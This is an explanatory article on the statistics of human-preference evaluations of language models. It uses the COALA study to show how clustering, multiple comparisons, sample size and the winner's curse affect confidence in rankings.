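Feng and Pilanci (2026), in *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU*, presented COALA, a low-cost method for training a language model to give answers that people prefer. They compared it with two rival training methods, DPO and ORPO, and with SFT, which is ordinary training on example answers. All four used the same Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The judges were 107 volunteers, 50 from a deep-learning class and 57 from the technology industry. For each of 25 educational questions, they chose the most helpful of four answers without knowing which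 method had produced which. They also picked the most positive of four film reviews 25 times. The educational results were:

| | COALA | DPO | SFT | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-choice share | 39.1% | 28.8% | 16.6% | 15.5% |
| Published margin of error | ±9.2 | ±8.6 | ±7.1 | ±6.8 |
| 95% confidence interval | 29.9–48.3% | 20.2–37.4% | 9.5–23.7% | 8.7–22.3% |

The margins come from the Wald formula, where p is the share and n the number of votes:

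margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

With p = 0.391 and n = 107, the 95% margin of error is 0.092, or 9.2 percentage points. If researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way should contain the true share.

Feng and Pilanci conclude that COALA's share is statistically distinct from the baselines because its interval lies entirely above those of SFT and ORPO. Their argument leaves out DPO, the runner-up, whose interval overlaps COALA's by more than seven points.

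### Comparing the top two

Overlapping intervals don't settle the matter, because a lead can be statistically clear even when the intervals overlap slightly. It is better to calculate a margin for the lead itself. In a vote where each judge picks one winner, a vote for COALA is also a vote that DPO didn't get, so the two shares tend to move in opposite directions. The standard error of the lead allows for this:

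standard error = √((p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²) ÷ n)

With n = 107, the standard error is 7.9 points, and COALA's lead over DPO is 10.3 ± 15.5 points. This 95% confidence interval runs from a 5-point lead for DPO to a 26-point lead for COALA.

An almost equivalent test leaves out the votes for the other two systems. COALA's and DPO's shares correspond to about 42 and 31 of 107 votes. If people liked the two equally, each of these 73 votes would be a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would happen about 24% of the time.

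Hung and Fithian (2016), in *Rank Verification for Exponential Families*, proved that an analyst may look at the results first and then test whichever system came out on top, however many candidates there are, as long as the test counts uneven splits in both directions. Their example is a poll of 890 Iowa Republicans in which Donald Trump had 276 votes and Ted Cruz 214, with ten or so other options behind them. A split that uneven would occur by chance only 0.6% of the time, so Trump's first place was secure without further correction. An analyst can then compare second with third, and so on, stopping at the first unclear result. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) adds the technical limit that the guarantee covers all repeats of a study taken together, but does not separately cover those in which one particular option wins.

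When the winner isn't clear, researchers can report which systems might still be the best. *Near Optimal Inference for the Best-Performing Algorithm* (Painsky, 2025) gives a simple rule for large samples, which is to keep every system whose share is within 2 × 1.96 × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁) ÷ n) of the leader's, where p₁ is the leader's share and n is the sample size. For COALA this distance is 18.5 points, which keeps DPO and excludes SFT and ORPO. With 95% confidence, the best of the four is COALA or DPO.

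The Wald formula works badly when there are few votes or the share is near 0% or 100%. A system with no votes out of 20 gets an interval of 0 ± 0, which wrongly implies that nobody could ever choose it. Wilson's formula, a standard alternative, gives 0% to 16%. For COALA, Wilson's interval is 30.4% to 48.6%, close to Wald's. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against formulas like Wald's for fewer than a few hundred data points, but notes that Wilson's also assumes independent votes.

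Each published interval also has its own 5% chance of missing the true share. Dividing that 5% among the four intervals gives 95% confidence that all of them contain their true shares, but widens COALA's margin from 9.2 to 11.8 points.

### What counts as one vote

These calculations use n = 107, as Feng and Pilanci did, but 107 people answering 25 questions gave 2,675 answers. The percentages must be shares of all 2,675 answers, because no whole number of votes out of 107 gives 39.1% (41 votes would be 38.3% and 42 would be 39.3%). They match 1,046 votes for COALA, 770 for DPO, 444 for SFT and 415 for ORPO.

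If all 2,675 answers were independent, COALA's lead would be 10.3 ± 3.1 points, and two equally good systems would produce a split this uneven about once in ten billion times. Whether the lead is inconclusive or overwhelming therefore depends on how many answers are counted as independent.

The answers aren't independent, because votes that share a person or a question tend to be alike. Statisticians call this clustering. One person may like short answers and choose them 25 times. One system may give a poor answer to a question, and then all 107 people see it. Feng and Pilanci print results for seven of the 25 questions, and the lead varies enormously:

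| Question | COALA | DPO | COALA's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is surrealism in art? | 65.4% | 10.3% | 55.1 |
| What was the Cold War? | 51.4% | 3.7% | 47.7 |
| What is the theory of Carl Jung? | 57.0% | 19.6% | 37.4 |
| What is a sonata? | 65.4% | 29.9% | 35.5 |
| What does glucose do? | 57.9% | 23.4% | 34.5 |
| Define the Enlightenment period. | 47.7% | 29.9% | 17.8 |
| What is the most valuable work of art? | 30.8% | 39.3% | −8.5 |
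| Average of these seven | 53.7% | 22.3% | 31.4 |
| Average of the other 18 | 33.4% | 31.3% | 2.1 |

DPO's figure for the Cold War and the last row come from subtraction. On the 18 questions without printed results, the two systems were almost tied. Most of COALA's lead came from a few questions, and a different set of 25 could have produced a much smaller or larger lead.

The design effect measures how much clustering costs. If votes come in clusters of m, and ρ is the correlation between two votes in the same cluster, then:

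design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Dividing the number of votes by the design effect gives the number of independent votes that would be equally informative. For the 2,675 answers, the results are:

| Correlation ρ | Clustered by person: effective votes | Margin on the lead | Clustered by question: effective votes | Margin on the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,675 | ±3.1 | 2,675 | ±3.1 |
| 0.05 | 1,216 | ±4.6 | 425 | ±7.8 |
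| 0.10 | 787 | ±5.7 | 231 | ±10.6 |
| 0.20 | 461 | ±7.5 | 120 | ±14.6 |
| 1 | 107 | ±15.5 | 25 | ±32.0 |

Using n = 107 treats each person's 25 answers as no more informative than one. That surely overstates how alike a person's answers are, but it ignores the correlation between different people's answers to the same question. At the same correlation, clustering by question adds more uncertainty than clustering by person, because each question has 107 votes while each person gave only 25.

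Few studies report these correlations. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which applies the design effect to votes used for training chatbots, calls their size an open question. Measurements do exist for AI judges, at least when one model repeats the same judgment. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models check each answer in a benchmark ten times. The correlation between repeated ratings was 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Asking the same AI judge again is therefore a poor substitute for adding prompts.

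### Estimating the margin from clustered votes

Researchers with the raw votes don't need to guess ρ. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the clustered standard error that works directly from the scores:

(clustered standard error)² = (ordinary standard error)² + (1 ÷ n²) × [sum of (sᵢ − s̄) × (sⱼ − s̄) over all pairs of different votes in the same cluster]

It can be applied to the lead by scoring each vote for COALA as 1, each vote for DPO as −1 and any other vote as 0. Here sᵢ is the score of vote i and s̄ is the average score. If votes on the same question lean the same way, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows, while the products of unrelated votes roughly cancel out.

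When every question has the same number of votes, a shortcut is to calculate the lead on each question and treat those 25 leads as the data. Results are printed for only seven questions, but together with the totals they allow a rough estimate. If COALA's lead was identical on the other 18 questions, the margin on its overall lead is ±7.0 points, the smallest value possible given the data. If the lead varied as much on those 18 as on the printed seven, the margin is about ±10.2 points, almost as large as the lead. These margins correspond to within-question correlations of about 0.03 and 0.08, respectively.

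Correlation within people adds to this. When everyone answers every question, the combined design effect is 1 + 24 × (correlation within people) + 106 × (correlation within questions). With correlations of 0.1 within people and 0.08 within questions, the design effect is 11.9 and COALA's lead over DPO is 10.3 ± 10.7 points. COALA is probably better than DPO on questions like these, but the study doesn't establish it, because the range includes zero.

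The bootstrap is another way to get the margin. A computer draws 25 questions at random from the 25, allowing repeats, and 107 people in the same way, then recalculates the lead from those people's answers to those questions. After several thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the leads form the confidence interval. The draws must keep each person's answers together, and each question's. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) tested a shortcut that draws raters afresh for each item, as if nobody had rated more than one. They used 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had all rated for safety, and simulated a comparison between a good model and a slightly worse one. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value (how often chance alone would produce a difference this large) was 0.045 when they kept each person's ratings together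 and 0.019 with the shortcut, which made the evidence look much stronger than it was.

Resampling only whole questions isn't enough when there are few judges. In a small study for *ProactBench* (2026), a test of whether chatbots anticipate what users need, eight online workers preferred one kind of response in 79.9% of 144 comparisons. The researchers resampled items and got an interval of 74.1% to 85.5%. But one worker chose that kind of response only 20% of the time and answered too fast to have read carefully, while six others chose it 80% to 100% of the time. Without that worker, the overall rate would be about 90%, which is above the interval.

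Mixed models handle both kinds of clustering in one equation. For the top two systems, it could be:

log-odds of choosing COALA over DPO = overall gap + this person's leaning + this question's leaning

The software estimates both the gap and how widely the leanings vary, and the standard error of the gap reflects both. Mixed models handle incomplete data well, such as when each person answers only some of the questions. But *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) found that when yes-or-no data are weakly clustered, the software can estimate the clustering as zero and revert to an ordinary model without warning. A suspiciously narrow interval is therefore a reason to check the estimated variation.

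All these methods treat the people and questions as random samples from a larger group. Volunteers from a deep-learning class and a technology company aren't a random sample of the people who might use a tutoring chatbot, and none of the intervals account for that difference.

### One output per prompt

Generative AI systems produce their outputs partly at random, so each output in a block is one of many the system could have produced. In the COALA study, SFT's answer about sonatas described a sonata as "a piece of music composed by a child". Another answer from SFT might have avoided the mistake, but all 107 people judged this one. Generating more answers, either by adding questions or by showing different people different answers to the same question, would average out such accidents, but recruiting more people to judge the same answers would not.

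Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, tried to remove some of this luck. A language model writes by repeatedly drawing the next word or word fragment at random, according to probabilities it has calculated. If two models use the same random numbers for these draws, identical models will write identical answers and similar models will often write similar ones. On benchmarks with right and wrong answers, sharing random numbers reduced the number of samples needed to compare two models by up to 75%. The method works best for closely related models, such as two versions of one model, and currently requires them to share a vocabulary.

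The researchers also show that sharing random numbers can change a ranking based on preferences, even with unlimited data. In their example, three models answer two prompts, each of which has one good and one bad answer:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the good answer, prompt 1 | 40% | 48% | 50% |
| Chance of the good answer, prompt 2 | 100% | 90% | 89% |
| Average win rate, separate random numbers | 15.45% | 15.68% | 16.23% |
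| Average win rate, shared random numbers | 5.25% | 2.25% | 3.00% |
| Win rate with ties as half-wins, either way | 50.4% | 49.6% | 50.0% |

Model 3 ranks first when the models use separate random numbers, but Model 1 ranks first when they share them. Corvelo Benz and colleagues take this as a sign that some published advantages may come from the randomness of generation. However, the change in ranking depends on their win rates giving no credit for ties, which are more common with shared random numbers. When each tie counts as half a win, as in the last row of the table, the results are the same under both methods and Model 1 ranks first.

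Ties also mattered in an experiment in which GPT-4o judged answers from six versions of Llama to 500 prompts. When the models generated answers using separate random numbers, an 8-billion-parameter model and a compressed copy of it had statistically indistinguishable win rates of 38.6% and 38.3%. When they used the same random numbers, the original led by 36.7% to 35.6%, and the two tied 24% more often.

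### How many votes are enough

Researchers can plan for uncertainty before they collect votes. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a formula for comparing two systems, where δ is the distance of the true win rate from 50%:

number of decisive votes ≈ 2.63 ÷ δ²

Decisive votes are those that aren't ties. With this many independent votes, a study has a 90% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. For a true win rate of 56%, δ is 0.06 and the study needs 731 votes. Because δ is squared, halving the difference quadruples the cost:

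| True win rate | 52% | 55% | 56% | 60% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive votes needed | 6,575 | 1,052 | 731 | 263 | 66 |

With more than two systems, only votes for the top two help to separate them. Suppose the true shares are 30% and 24%. Of the people who choose one of these two, 30 ÷ 54 = 55.6% choose the leader, so the comparison needs about 850 such votes. They make up only 54% of the total, so the study needs about 1,580 votes in all. In one step:

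total votes ≈ 10.5 × (p₁ + p₂) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

If the true shares equal those observed in the COALA study, it would take about 670 independent votes to distinguish COALA from DPO. A study with 107 votes would detect the difference only about a quarter of the time.

Lee checked how many real comparisons fall short of the votes they need. In data from Chatbot Arena, 34 pairs of models had at least 200 decisive votes. Most weren't close, and the median win rate of the better model was about 82%, which takes only 26 votes to detect. But six of the 34 pairs (18%) were within ten points of even, and half of those would need more than about 500 votes. On MT-Bench, which uses a fixed set of prompts, three of 15 pairs were that close, and they would need a median of 1,878 votes. The proportion within ten points was 14% in Pick-a-Pic, a collection of votes on AI images, and 41% in BigCodeArena, where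 people compare programs. The first two counts are small, and popular pairs aren't typical of all pairs, but close contests are common. Lee concludes that an inconclusive result often means there were too few votes, and that researchers shouldn't report it as proof that two systems are equally good.

Lee suggests estimating δ from a pilot study of 30 to 100 votes. That can rule out hopeless projects, but it is too imprecise to set an exact vote budget. A pilot of 50 votes with a 56% win rate has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the number of votes needed could be anything from under 100 to far more than anyone could collect. It is safer to decide in advance how large a lead would matter and plan for enough votes to detect it.

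The formula assumes independent votes, so its result has to be multiplied by the design effect when votes are clustered. Lee found that clustering by prompt made almost no difference in Chatbot Arena, because visitors bring their own prompts and rarely repeat one. Clustering matters more in a study like COALA's, which has 107 votes on each of its 25 questions. If the correlation between answers to the same question is 0.08, even an unlimited number of participants answering those 25 questions would leave a margin of ±9.1 points on the lead. Spreading the existing 2,675 answers over 50 questions would cut the margin from about ±9.5 to ±7.1 points, ignoring any correlation between answers from the same person.

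Pandita and colleagues instead recommend more raters per item. Their simulations test how well a model reproduces people's judgments of each item, and metrics that depend on the spread of opinion need many raters per item. Adding prompts usually helps more when estimating a system's share across all prompts.

### Many rivals and many dimensions

Each extra test raises the chance of finding a difference that is only luck. Four systems form six pairs, and if all four are equally good, six independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false winner 26% of the time. The tests aren't independent, since each system appears in three of them, and in Mandujano Reyes's simulation the rate was 19%. Comparing a new system with three rivals on four dimensions takes 12 tests, which would produce at least one false winner 46% of the time if the systems were equally good and the tests independent.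 The halo effect would lower that rate, because verdicts on different dimensions tend to agree.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. Holm's method gives the same protection and finds at least as many significant results. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its limit. With p-values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04, only the first is significant under Bonferroni, where the limit is 0.017, but all three are significant under Holm. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected proportion of false findings among the significant results. The software library *evalci* (2026) applies Holm or Benjamini–Hochberg to every pair, including pairs the researcher might prefer not to report.

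The correction can change conclusions. Mandujano Reyes compared six language models on 1,497 exam questions. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction, and three did afterwards. In the COALA study, COALA scored 42.7% and DPO 24.8% on the film reviews, a lead of 17.9 ± 15.2 points (n = 107). Correcting for two sets of questions widens the margin to ±17.4, which is still slightly smaller than the lead.

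Researchers need fewer tests if they only want to claim that the winner is the best on each dimension. Hung and Fithian's method then requires one test per dimension, between the winner and the runner-up, so four dimensions take four tests rather than the 24 needed to compare every pair.

Leaderboards with automatic scoring have the same problem on a larger scale. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) examined the top ten entries on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks. Of the 45 possible pairs, 39 had differences that were statistically unclear or under two points, and no pair could be separated using an interval that allowed for all 45 comparisons at once. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) tested 394 pairs of neighbours on another leaderboard and found that 391 lacked statistical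 support, even without a correction for multiple comparisons. Neighbours are the hardest pairs to separate, so these results don't make the whole ranking meaningless, but a difference of one place is usually very weak evidence that one entry is better than another.

### Why the winner's share is usually too high

If four systems are equally good and 107 people each cast one independent vote, each system's expected share is 25%, but the highest share will average about 30%. The highest share tends to be inflated by luck, an effect known as the winner's curse.

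*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the size of the bias when researchers choose the best of K noisy estimates. If the measurement errors average zero, it is:

expected overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured results, h² is the fraction of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ is the average maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.03 for K = 4 and 1.54 for K = 10. If measured results have a standard deviation of 6 points and half their variance is real, the best of four candidates looks about 3 points better than it is. The bias grows with the number of candidates and shrinks as votes are added.

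Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues estimated the bias in the top scores on 14 AI benchmarks (*SOTA or Luck?*, 2026). They repeatedly drew a smaller random set of tasks, ranked the systems again, and measured how far the new winner's score exceeded its score on the full set. After scaling the results for sample size, they estimated that the top scores were between 0.09 and 3.86 points too high. The largest correction was for a benchmark with only 50 tasks and 81 competing models. On AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares answers in pairs, the correction lowered the top win rate from 77.8% to 77.3%. As a check, they picked winners using half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

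The bias arises only when people choose which figure to highlight based on the results. If Feng and Pilanci would have reported COALA's share whether it won or lost, selection hasn't inflated the 39.1%. But researchers often choose among several versions of their system before the final comparison, and readers rarely learn how many they tried. Yang and Chen cite a case in which Meta privately tested 27 versions of Llama 4 on a public arena before a release and published the best. Versions of one model tend to succeed and fail together, so Yang and Chen estimate that 27 of them require the same correction as 5 to 19 independent attempts, depending on how similar the versions are.

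Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing a version on one set of prompts and judges and testing it on another, since luck in the first round doesn't affect the second. With a fixed budget, they can do this by splitting the prompts in half, picking the winner on one half and reporting its win rate on the other. This widens the margin of error, because the published figure is based on only half the prompts.
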